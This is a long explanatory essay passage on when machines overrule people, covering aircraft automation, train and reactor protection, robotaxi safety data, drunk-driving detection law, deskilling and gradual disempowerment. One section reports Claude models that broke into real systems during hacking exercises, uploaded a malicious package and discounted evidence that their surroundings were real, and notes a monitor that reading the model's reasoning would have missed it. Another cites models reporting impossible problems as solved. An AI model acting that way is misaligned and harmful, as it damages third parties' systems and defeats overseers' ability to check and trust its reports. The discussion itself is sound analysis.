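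The Boeing 737 MAX had a worse version of this fault. Its engines sat further forward than those of older 737s, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the tail to push the nose down. MCAS took its reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor. If a pilot countered MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, it stopped, waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again.

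On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor gave wrong readings from take-off. The captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. Five months later, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in a similar way and 157 people died.

In principle, the pilots could overrule MCAS by using two switches to cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. A crew had used those switches on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before, with an off-duty pilot helping in the cockpit, and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the next day's crew never worked out what was happening. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but by then they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. They therefore restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

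The second of the four tests of control is who can overrule a decision in time for it to matter. These crashes show why timing is part of the test, since a switch is of little use to someone who does not know what it is for or who reaches it too late. The version of MCAS that American regulators approved in November 2020 compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

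### When pilots must follow the machine

A rule can also give a machine authority that it has no means of enforcing. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate to direct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots then fly the manoeuvre, or on some newer Airbus models the autopilot does.

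On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing 757 were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone while a colleague rested, told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their onboard collision-avoidance system signalled them to climb. The cargo crew's system signalled them to descend, and they did. The Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people aboard died, most of them children on a school trip.

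The existing rules had not made clear whether pilots should follow the onboard system or the controller when the two disagreed. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets flying standards, afterwards required pilots to follow the onboard system even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This is mostly because the systems on the two aircraft can coordinate within seconds, while the controller sees a radar picture that is several seconds old and may not know what instructions the crews have received from those systems.

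The collision avoidance system is a small real example of how Asimov's Machines ran the world, through advice. It does not block any of the pilot's commands, but a pilot who ignores its advice breaks the rules and probably risks their career. The advice also overrules the controller, who may not know about it until the pilot reports it. The system's authority is extremely narrow, however. It lasts for perhaps half a minute, covers only climbing and descending, and ends when the aircraft are clear of each other.

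### Trains and cars

Train drivers have less say than pilots. Under the European Train Control System, an onboard computer calculates the highest speed at each point from which the train can still stop or slow down in time. If the driver exceeds that speed, the computer gives a warning and then applies the brakes, which the driver cannot release while the train is over the limit. The driver may pass a stop signal, for instance when it is broken, only slowly and with the signaller's permission.

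Two crashes show what happens without such protection. In 2013 a Spanish train entered a curve near Santiago de Compostela at about 180 km/h, more than twice the limit, while the driver was on the phone to the conductor. About 80 people died. The older equipment there did not enforce the speed limit on the curve. In 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal while its driver was sending text messages, and 25 people died in the collision. Congress then required automatic protection on the main American lines, and railways finished installing it on some 57,500 miles of route in December 2020. The National Transportation Safety Board had been asking for it for about half a century.

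Under international rules, drivers can interrupt a car's automatic emergency braking, for example by flooring the accelerator. The European Union has required this braking in all new cars since July 2024 for vehicles ahead and since July 2026 for pedestrians and cyclists. An American rule from 2024 gave carmakers until September 2029 to fit similar systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found that such systems cut rear-end crashes by about half. The version that detects pedestrians cut crashes with pedestrians by about a quarter, but made no difference on unlit roads at night.

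These systems also sometimes brake when nothing is in the way. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into some Tesla models after receiving 354 complaints in nine months of sudden braking with no obstacle ahead. Such braking is part of C in the threshold rule, the harm done by blocking an action that was fine, and it can be serious on a motorway with a lorry close behind. The speed assistance described earlier is weaker still, since the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator.

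A train driver has less say than a car driver, despite having more training, partly because a train can only speed up or slow down, and stopping it is nearly always safe. But the train driver is also an employee operating someone else's machine, whereas the car driver owns the car and votes. Pilots, reactor operators and nurses are in the same position as the train driver. They accepted the limits along with the job, and the limits protect passengers, patients or neighbours as well as themselves. The woman at the flooded road had not accepted any such limits. Private individuals do sometimes use machines they can't overrule, such as rental scooters that slow to walking pace in pedestrian zones, but they can always get off.

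Some countries are considering stronger measures against impaired drivers, but today's cars mostly advise the driver, resist the driver's inputs, or make corrections the driver can undo.

### Reactors and power grids

A nuclear reactor's protection system has about as much authority as any machine in civilian life. It monitors quantities such as neutron levels, temperature and coolant pressure. If any of these goes outside its limits, the system drops control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within a few seconds. The operators can also start a shutdown, but they cannot cancel one once it has begun.

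The protection system avoids the weakness of MCAS by using several sensors for each quantity. A common arrangement has four channels and shuts the reactor down if any two detect danger. If each channel has a 1 percent chance of missing a real danger, the probability that at least three miss it, and the system fails to act, is about 4 × 0.01³, or 4 in a million. If each channel also has a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm, the probability that at least two do so, and shut the reactor down needlessly, is about 6 × 0.01², or 6 in 10,000. These figures assume that the channels fail independently. The sensors over Bilbao did not, because two froze together and the aircraft's computers accepted their wrong readings.

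At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, people overruled the machine and made things worse. After a fault in the cooling system, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and emergency pumps soon began forcing water into it. The operators did not know that a valve had stuck open and coolant was escaping. One instrument indicated that there was too much water, so they cut the flow, and about half the core melted. At Chernobyl seven years later, operators had disabled several automatic protections before the test that destroyed the reactor. Those who favour letting machines overrule people can fairly cite both accidents, because in each case trained people intervened while misunderstanding what was happening.

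On the power grid, relays detect short circuits and overloads and open circuit breakers in a fraction of a second, before anyone could object. Some relays also block human commands. If an engineer tries to close a breaker between two parts of the grid that are out of step, a synchronism-check relay prevents it, because joining them could wreck equipment. The engineer in the opening scenario, who wants to reconnect a dark district, would find this familiar. She would be more surprised if software blocked the connection because it predicted a later overload. Today such software normally shows her the forecast and lets her decide.

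Grid protection can also cause the harm it exists to prevent. On 28 April 2025 the voltage rose across Spain, and protection devices began disconnecting power stations. These devices were designed to protect the equipment at each plant rather than to keep the whole grid running. Each disconnection pushed the voltage higher, so more stations disconnected, and within seconds Spain and Portugal had lost almost all their electricity. According to the Spanish government's investigation, some stations disconnected before the voltage was high enough to permit it.

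None of these devices needs AI. Control rooms mostly use AI for reading documents, forecasting and searching. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of software that uses generative AI to analyse reports of planned outages, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, also in California, was introducing an AI tool for searching its technical documents. In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several other countries advised operators of industrial machinery against using language models to make safety decisions. The Carnegie study described earlier predicts that grids will come to depend on AI anyway. This could happen without AI ever blocking a command, if operators can no longer balance supply and demand without its forecasts.

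### Hospitals

Infusion pumps much like the one in the opening scenario already exist. Many hospital pumps contain a list of drugs, each with a soft and a hard dose limit. A nurse can override the soft limit but not the hard one. Staff can generally still avoid both limits by entering a rate without choosing a drug from the list, and the doctor with the drug-tolerant patient would probably do that. This workaround is useful to her, but it also lets through a dose with an extra zero typed by mistake, which the limits were meant to stop.

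The best evidence for AI itself comes from medicine, in a role where it gives nobody orders. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system first assessed each scan, sent it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas.

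Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for those without it. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer were correctly cleared, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms. The trial's main outcome was the rate of cancers found between screenings, some of which screening had missed. That rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's preset margin for showing that screening with AI was no worse.

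This is encouraging but indirect evidence for step 3, which requires machines to err less than people, because the trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and no group had AI alone. The AI didn't overrule anyone either. Its one modest power was to decide whether a second radiologist looked at a scan. A radiologist reading alone can disagree with the AI about what the scan shows, but doesn't learn what a second reader would have seen. If hospitals adopt the method and train fewer radiologists, going back to two readers for every scan will get harder.

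### Interlocks and general models

Apart from the screening software and the experimental jet, almost everything described so far is an interlock or something close to one. An interlock blocks or triggers an action whenever a fixed condition holds. Victorian railway engineers built them out of metal bars that stopped a signalman from setting conflicting routes. A reactor protection system has many more inputs but works on the same principle. Engineers can list its conditions and test them one by one, and it responds to the same readings in the same way each time.

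General AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have no such list. They learn abilities from enormous amounts of data, without anyone writing those abilities down as rules, so they can deal with situations their makers never considered. For the same reason, nobody can test them against every condition.

An interlock with bad data is consistently wrong, as MCAS was. It also has no information about the person it overrules, so it cannot tell whether a doctor has prescribed a high dose by mistake or chosen the risk deliberately. A general model could read the patient's notes, find that he has become tolerant of the drug, and allow the dose. Machines would need something like this ability to judge human actions across ordinary life, as in the scenario, because nobody could write an interlock for every bath, road and painkiller.

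Many systems combine the two. A car with emergency braking may use a neural network trained on images to recognise pedestrians and a simple rule to decide when to brake. Engineers can check the rule thoroughly, but the whole system is only as reliable as the recognition, which may explain the unnecessary braking and the trouble on unlit roads.

### Are general models reliable enough to supervise?

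A supervisor has to be right nearly every time, and an average score may not show whether it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants.

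The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Visual perception was involved in 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with those than with text. Such errors matter when a machine has to see whether water is deep or a patient is breathing.

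Kelly and colleagues chose their starting questions partly because at least one of five models had got each of them wrong, so the results do not give an error rate for ordinary work. They can still be roughly compared with the tests of Auto GCAS, which performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. A statistical rule of thumb is that zero failures in n trials implies, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below 3/n, which here is about 0.18 percent. The best general models' error rate on questions about mugs and neon signs was at least ten times that limit. Recovering a jet is a much narrower task, but interlocks are reliable in large part because their tasks are narrow.

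Reliability also varies between models in ways that a single test can miss. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems of one set in every run, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs. On the first run alone, the two models' scores were close enough for their margins of error to overlap. Reporting an impossible problem as solved would be worse in a control room than plain inconsistency. When software finds no safe way of restoring power, an engineer can plan around that only if the software reports it instead of presenting a false solution.

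Repetition might correct some of these errors. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the top five models all got every family right in at least one of four tries, so they had the ability but used it inconsistently. A supervising system could ask the model several times and act on the majority answer, much as a reactor counts votes from four channels. That works only if the errors are independent. If a model misreads an image for the same reason each time, the wrong answer will win the vote, as the frozen sensors' readings did over Bilbao.

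Evidence of shared errors comes from four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In July 2026 Anthropic attributed the first three incidents it disclosed largely to the models' false belief that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real.

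In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then reran parts of the episode with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding work, were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system.

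That last result suggests that the model could interpret the evidence but did so badly because it was in the middle of a task. A supervising system is always in the middle of a task. It may have to decide whether an alarm is a drill or whether a sensor has failed, and it might discount evidence that would stop it from completing its instructions. The difference between the copies suggests that a second system could catch such errors by reviewing the raw evidence without seeing the first one's reasoning. Anthropic found that one of its own monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it read the model's reasoning and accepted that nothing was real, so it was not an independent check.

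The models had been instructed to carry out cyberattacks and lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise. Other safeguards would have worked better than the monitor that failed. One set of classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous activity, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. General models and related systems therefore already have a form of override authority, but over other AI systems rather than people.

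Newer models also do better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Its successors Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released within months of it, did so about 30 percent of the time, which is still unacceptable for anything that controls a breaker. Anthropic is cautious about how far a simulation predicts real-world behaviour, and it admits that its testing before release did not reveal how serious the problem was.

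### How much of the first two steps holds today

Delegation to machines has largely happened already if "machines" includes relays, autopilots and train computers. No modern grid could run for long without automatic protection, and railways and airlines have built their operations around it. Delegation to AI is much less complete. AI systems forecast, search and sort in many of these services, but people could still do most of that work without them, though more slowly and sometimes less accurately.

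Machines also overrule people already, and did so before there were computers. Automatic reactor shutdown has never followed the Observer article's principle that robots observe while humans decide. But the machines with the firmest authority each guard against a short list of failures. They mostly overrule trained staff at work, and engineers and regulators can change their limits. A system that stops trains at signals has de facto control over whether a train passes a signal, but over very little else. Banks let learned models decline suspicious card payments, which affects private people every day, but the customer can usually confirm the payment or use another card. The scenario needs machines that judge ordinary people's actions case by case and leave them no way round the decision, and no critical service works like that yet.

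The opening section gave each step an illustrative 80 percent chance. Delegation should now have a higher figure. So should override if interlocks count, since they already exist. If override requires general models with authority over people, its chance depends on whether those models become as dependable as interlocks while still understanding context, and whether anyone would then give them that authority. The long delays over Auto GCAS and train protection suggest that institutions can resist a proven safety device for decades, though in both cases they gave way after enough people had died.

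## Why override authority might spread and become hard to withdraw

Railways and air forces took decades to let machines overrule their staff, but have shown no sign of going back. Step 3 of the argument, expansion, is that as machines come to make fewer mistakes than people, they will gain this authority across ordinary life. Step 4, lock-in, is that people will then be unable to take it back. Driving is the best test of both steps because the machines are already on the road and American politicians have fought for years over how much authority a car should have.

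### Why refusals go unnoticed

If a machine lets someone do something dangerous and she dies, there is an investigation and often a lawsuit, but there is nothing to investigate if it stops someone who would have come to no harm.

Suppose a company has a million bath robots in people's homes that limit the water to 46°C, and the hot water injures a few people each year. After each injury, lawyers and reporters ask why the limit was not lower, but hardly anyone asks why it was not higher, since the company can't tell a bath that was too cool from one that somebody enjoyed. If the limit drops by a degree every few years, it will eventually reach 38°C, even though nobody decided that old people should bathe in lukewarm water. Drug regulators face similar incentives, because an official who approves a dangerous drug can expect an inquiry, while patients who die waiting for a good one seldom know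 that it was on the way.

This pressure weakens when many people notice the refusals. Drivers know at once when their car brakes for no reason, which is why Tesla owners sent regulators hundreds of complaints. Drivers are also numerous, and they vote. We should therefore expect limits to tighten most where the people refused are few, old or ill, such as patients who tolerate high doses of painkillers.

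### Robotaxis against human drivers

Robotaxis now provide the comparison with machines that the 94 percent figure for human error lacked. By the end of June 2026, cars from Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven more than 270 million miles in five American metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It puts the reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death at 95 percent, or 55 crashes, which implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

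These are the company's own figures, but insurance claims show similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance. So emergency braking and similar aids do not bring human drivers' claim rates close to those of the robotaxis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage. It can't give crash rates, but its results are consistent with an earlier finding that Waymo's largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

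Waymo's benchmark of average human driving includes drunk and reckless drivers. Drunk drivers are involved in about 30 percent of American road deaths. If they were also involved in 30 percent of the benchmark's serious crashes, excluding those would still leave about 41 crashes, against 3 for Waymo. A more serious limitation is that it rarely snows in any of the five areas. The figures also come from one company's cars, so they do not show that machines in general drive this well.

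The same crash rate can seem low to a driver and high to a transport minister. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have a serious crash about once every 4.7 million miles. At that rate, a woman who drives 12,000 miles a year would have one every 390 years on average, so she can reasonably think of herself as safe. A minister responsible for a million drivers like her would expect about 2,600 serious crashes a year, but only about 130 if Waymo's cars did the driving. The minister could therefore want to stop them all from driving, even without considering any of them a bad driver.

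### Human drivers as drunk robots

Before most such figures existed, Sparrow and Howard (2017) argued in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that driving should be illegal once cars can drive themselves more safely than their owners can. In their view, people may have a right to risk their own lives, but have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who have not agreed to it. The public accepts the danger of ordinary driving because it seems necessary for getting around, but rejects drunk driving because it adds needless danger. Once self-driving cars are safer, human drivers become "the moral equivalent of drunk robots", because taking the wheel also adds needless danger.

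The comparison with drunk driving has some basis. American studies have found that a driver at the legal alcohol limit is roughly three to four times as likely to crash as a sober one. By Waymo's figures, the average human driver is in injury crashes about five and a half times as often as its cars are. The measures differ, but the gap is of a similar size.

The argument works only if the wish to drive oneself counts for very little. As Sparrow and Howard note, lower speed limits would also save lives, so society already accepts some deaths for the sake of convenience. Crash figures can't settle how much danger to others a freedom can justify, because that is a question about values. The argument also covers only danger to others, so it gives no reason to refuse the mother her hot bath and little reason to stop the woman at the flood, unless rescuers would have to go in after her.

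Liability could carry the restrictions further. Sparrow and Howard imagine a driver who takes over from a self-driving system and badly injures someone. The victim sues, arguing that taking the wheel was negligent, and wins if the system was much less likely to crash. In another case, the victim sues the manufacturer for offering manual control. Sparrow and Howard add in a footnote that this victim might even be the driver. This matters because it gives manufacturers a reason to protect customers from themselves. The family of a woman scalded in her bath could sue a robot maker on the same grounds, so a principle about danger to others could end up restricting risks people take only with themselves.

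Insurance puts gentler pressure on people to give up driving. Sparrow and Howard expect policies to be cheaper for those who do. But self-driving cars don't make a human driver more dangerous, and she may have fewer crashes if the cars around her are good at avoiding her. Her premium should rise only if careful drivers switch first and leave insurers with the reckless ones.

Competition can encourage companies to give machines override authority, though it favours delegation more reliably. A carmaker saves money by leaving out the steering wheel and pedals, and hire companies would rather rent out cars that customers can't crash. But a car that refuses its owner's commands is harder to sell than one that obeys them, because buyers who like machines that do things for them still dislike being stopped from doing things themselves.

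Sparrow and Howard make a similar point when they explain that the public might accept driverless cars after resisting speed limiters, because a self-driving system frees people from a chore instead of restricting how they drive. If enough people choose to read instead of drive, manufacturers may drop manual control because few customers will pay for it. Cars without steering wheels would then have complete override authority, even though the public never voted to give it to them.

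Sparrow and Howard doubt that governments could ban human driving outright, because people keep their cars for about ten years and some love driving. They think it more plausible that laws will require new cars to have no manual option, or forbid manual driving on public roads in cars that can drive themselves. Either law would leave human and machine drivers sharing the roads for years, which makes both less safe. People may learn to cut in front of cautious machines, knowing they will give way. Each person who stops driving would then strengthen the case against letting others continue.

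### A law that lets cars refuse drunk drivers

A law that the US Congress passed in 2021 would give every new car some authority to override its driver. It is named after the Abbas family of Michigan, five of whom died when a driver with almost four times the legal blood-alcohol level hit their car. According to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, the law orders the agency to require technology that detects impairment without any action by the driver and can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". The agency had until November 2024 to issue the rule. Crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in 2023.

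NHTSA attributes the delay mainly to the error rate. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and the agency says that even 99.9 percent accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors. That looks too low, because a system that wrongly stopped one sober trip in a thousand would do so about 227 million times a year. Americans drove drunk an estimated 127 million times in 2020, so nearly two-thirds of the drivers the system stopped would be sober.

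The threshold rule for overriding people might still favour such a system. The agency estimates that deaths in alcohol-related crashes cost society about 165 billion dollars in 2023. If the system prevented all of them, it would be worth having as long as wrongly stopped trips cost drivers less than about 730 dollars each on average. Most missed trips cost much less, although a missed drive to hospital could cost far more. The calculation leaves out any objection to cars assessing their drivers at all, which has dominated the political debate.

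Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, told the House that the dashboard would become "your judge, your jury, and your executioner". The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* reports his example of a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, and whose car then classifies her as impaired. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against his attempt to defund the law. Reason's *All New Cars Could Have Mandatory Surveillance Tech* (2026) reports that 57 Republicans voted against him, and that another member tried in April to attach a repeal to a surveillance bill.

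Opponents did better in June, when the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 for a transport budget that would block money for writing the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). Under the amendment, the transport secretary only "may study" the technology, according to the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026). A press release from Rep. Michael Cloud's office, *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*, quotes a colleague's complaint about "Big Brother riding shotgun". MADD replies that the law authorises no tracking, data sharing or remote shutdown. That answers the fear of government control, but not Massie's objection to the car acting on its own. By late October NHTSA had not formally proposed a rule, according to Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026).

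Five years after Congress voted for it, this authority has not stopped any drivers, which counts against step 3 as a short-term forecast. The longer term depends on whether the carmakers' objection or Massie's matters more. If sensors improved enough to wrongly stop only one sober trip in a million, there would be about 227,000 wrong refusals a year. Carmakers' complaints about errors would then lose much of their force, but Massie's complaint would be as strong as before.

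People object much less when the machine overrules somebody else. Massie himself suggested fitting breath-test locks to the cars of convicted drunk drivers instead. Auto Express' *Alcohol lock devices that cut drink-drive reoffending by 67% are wanted* reports that 82 percent of drivers in a British survey of 2,395 supported such locks for repeat offenders. Override authority could spread this way, one unpopular group at a time, but even that is not automatic. CalMatters' *Lawmakers gut major DUI reform through ‘hostile amendments’* (2026) describes a California bill that would have extended the locks from repeat offenders to everyone convicted of drunk driving, as most states already do. In August a Senate committee removed the key provision. Its staff had worried about the cost, and opponents of similar bills had argued that those bills would penalise poor offenders unfairly.

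### The person kept for emergencies

People may lose the ability to take back control even if no law forbids it, and this is enough for lock-in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators lose this ability in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable. They cannot automate everything, so they keep the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator then has to handle only the hardest situations, without the regular practice that would prepare her for them.

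Bainbridge thought this would weaken both manual and mental skills. An operator who seldom controls a process makes clumsier corrections, and then can't easily tell whether odd behaviour comes from the process or from her own actions. She also thinks more slowly, because people recall knowledge best when they use it often. Watching doesn't keep her in practice, since even motivated people struggle to concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Sparrow and Howard cite estimates that someone who has stopped attending to the road needs at least 2 seconds, and perhaps more than 30, to understand what is going on. At 20 m/s, a car covers 40 metres in 2 seconds.

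Bainbridge also warned that the first generation of supervisors hides the problem, because they learned to do the job by hand before it was automated and their successors will not have done so. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Managers will probably find this hard to accept, since they bought the system partly to save money on operators.

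The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

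If using AI caused that drop, the doctors lost about a fifth of their detection rate in three months, which is alarmingly fast. But the study was observational, and other things changed too. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, less than they had found without it three months earlier. Either the AI helped little, or the second group of patients had fewer adenomas, or haste affected every examination. If the second or third explanation is right, deskilling explains less of the drop. The study also did not test whether the doctors would recover their old rate if they stopped using AI.

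Deskilling, the loss of an ability because a machine has taken over the task that exercised it, is not always a loss of control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, point out that a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered in their sense. The skills that matter for lock-in are those people would need to run a service without the machine, or to judge whether its limits are sensible. These skills may decline before the machine arrives, through what *Gradual Disempowerment* calls "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop acquiring skills that they expect AI to replace. A medical student who expects machines to read scans by the time she qualifies has a good reason to choose another speciality, and the resulting shortage of radiologists gives hospitals another reason to buy the machines.

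### When switching off costs too much

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 gives some idea of what withdrawing a supervising machine would involve. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to a program that runs on many organisations' Windows computers. The program supervises other software, not people, and blocks anything that looks like an attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover.

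CrowdStrike's customers were free to leave afterwards, but the company reported later that year that it was retaining about 97 percent of its subscription revenue. Going without a program to supervise and protect their computers would have been reckless, so customers who left would have had to give similar powers to a competitor's program.

The fear that this could happen to a whole society became widely known in 2000 through "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a Wired magazine essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy quoted a passage which argues that people would let machines make more decisions because the machines' decisions gave better results, though people would never deliberately hand over power and the machines would never seize it. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for humans to make intelligently, and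 people would depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". Joy found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but thought the argument deserved an answer.

The passage conflates complexity, which means that people cannot make the decisions themselves, with dependence, which means that they cannot survive unless someone or something makes them. Nobody could balance a modern grid by hand in the fraction of a second its relays take, and switching them all off would be disastrous, but engineers understand the relays and adjust their settings. People who depend on a machine can still control it if they can change its limits. The passage describes lock-in only if they lose that ability too, which is why the loss of skill Bainbridge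 describes is more worrying than dependence alone.

People may also dismantle what they would need to return to human control. Sparrow and Howard expect that once no humans drive, cities will no longer need traffic lights, road signs or speed limit signs, because cars will get the same information from a network. Removing them would be a sensible way to save money, but a city that had done so could not return to human driving just by repealing a law. It would also have to put its signs back up and teach a generation to read them.

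### Gradual disempowerment

The most developed argument that people could lose control without a takeover is *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors. It makes six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems shape people's future, and at present they broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
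3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. For example, companies can turn economic power into political influence.
6. If they all drift together, people could lose any meaningful influence over outcomes, and perhaps even the means to survive.

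The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' labour has more reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content than one that lives on taxes from AI companies. Kulveit and his co-authors point out that even the worst regimes in history relied on human soldiers, officials and workers, which limited what they could do.

The paper covers the economy, culture and states, not machines that stop people from doing dangerous things, so it does not directly support step 3. It describes institutions that stop needing people, whereas in the supervision scenario they may go on looking after people very carefully. But it does bear on lock-in, because people who want to withdraw a machine's authority need some leverage over institutions. Pilots and train drivers can strike, but if the railway runs without drivers and the treasury without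 their taxes, their objections are easier to ignore. The argument is theoretical, though, and voters who do no paid work, such as pensioners, often get their way today.

Two of its co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also looked for early signs of disempowerment in individuals. With Sharma and McCain, they searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, a potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked the AI for permission to make basic decisions. Others sent romantic messages it had written for them unchanged, and a few later regretted it.

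Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, since they could seldom tell from a chat log what the user did next. They also studied a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, although the researchers do not know why. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average.

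None of these users faced an override, because a chatbot cannot stop anyone from sending their own message. The study is still relevant to how override authority might spread, because the rare people who handed over their judgement tended to like it. A company that trains its products on customer ratings would get little warning from them that something was wrong. The low rates, however, do not suggest that people in general are eager to be told what to do.

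### Why people might keep control

American regulators once gave cars the authority to override their drivers, but public opposition ended it. New cars of the 1974 model year would not start unless the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated this, partly because a heavy bag of shopping on the passenger seat could also stop the car from starting. Before the end of 1974, Congress barred regulators from requiring the device. States later passed laws requiring drivers to wear belts, and about nine in ten Americans in front seats now do, so most of the safety gain came without giving cars that authority.

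Governments have also withdrawn authority from newer automated systems. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the service the next year. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used averaged income data to demand money from welfare recipients, often wrongly and without legal authority. The government took more than four years to abandon the scheme and refund hundreds of thousands of people.

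These cases are strong evidence against the idea that machines always keep authority once they have it. The seat-belt device and Robodebt are the better counterexamples, because in both cases people took the decision back. California removed only one company's driverless cars, and Waymo went on expanding. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's software returned in an improved form. People often respond to a faulty machine by demanding a better one, which leaves the authority with machines.

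An automated system is also easier to withdraw while an alternative is still available. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped at junctions while they waited for remote staff to confirm that they could proceed. Waymo suspended its service until the next day. Human drivers kept traffic moving that evening by treating the dark lights as stop signs. Suspending the service would have been a much harder decision if robotaxis had been carrying most of the city's residents.

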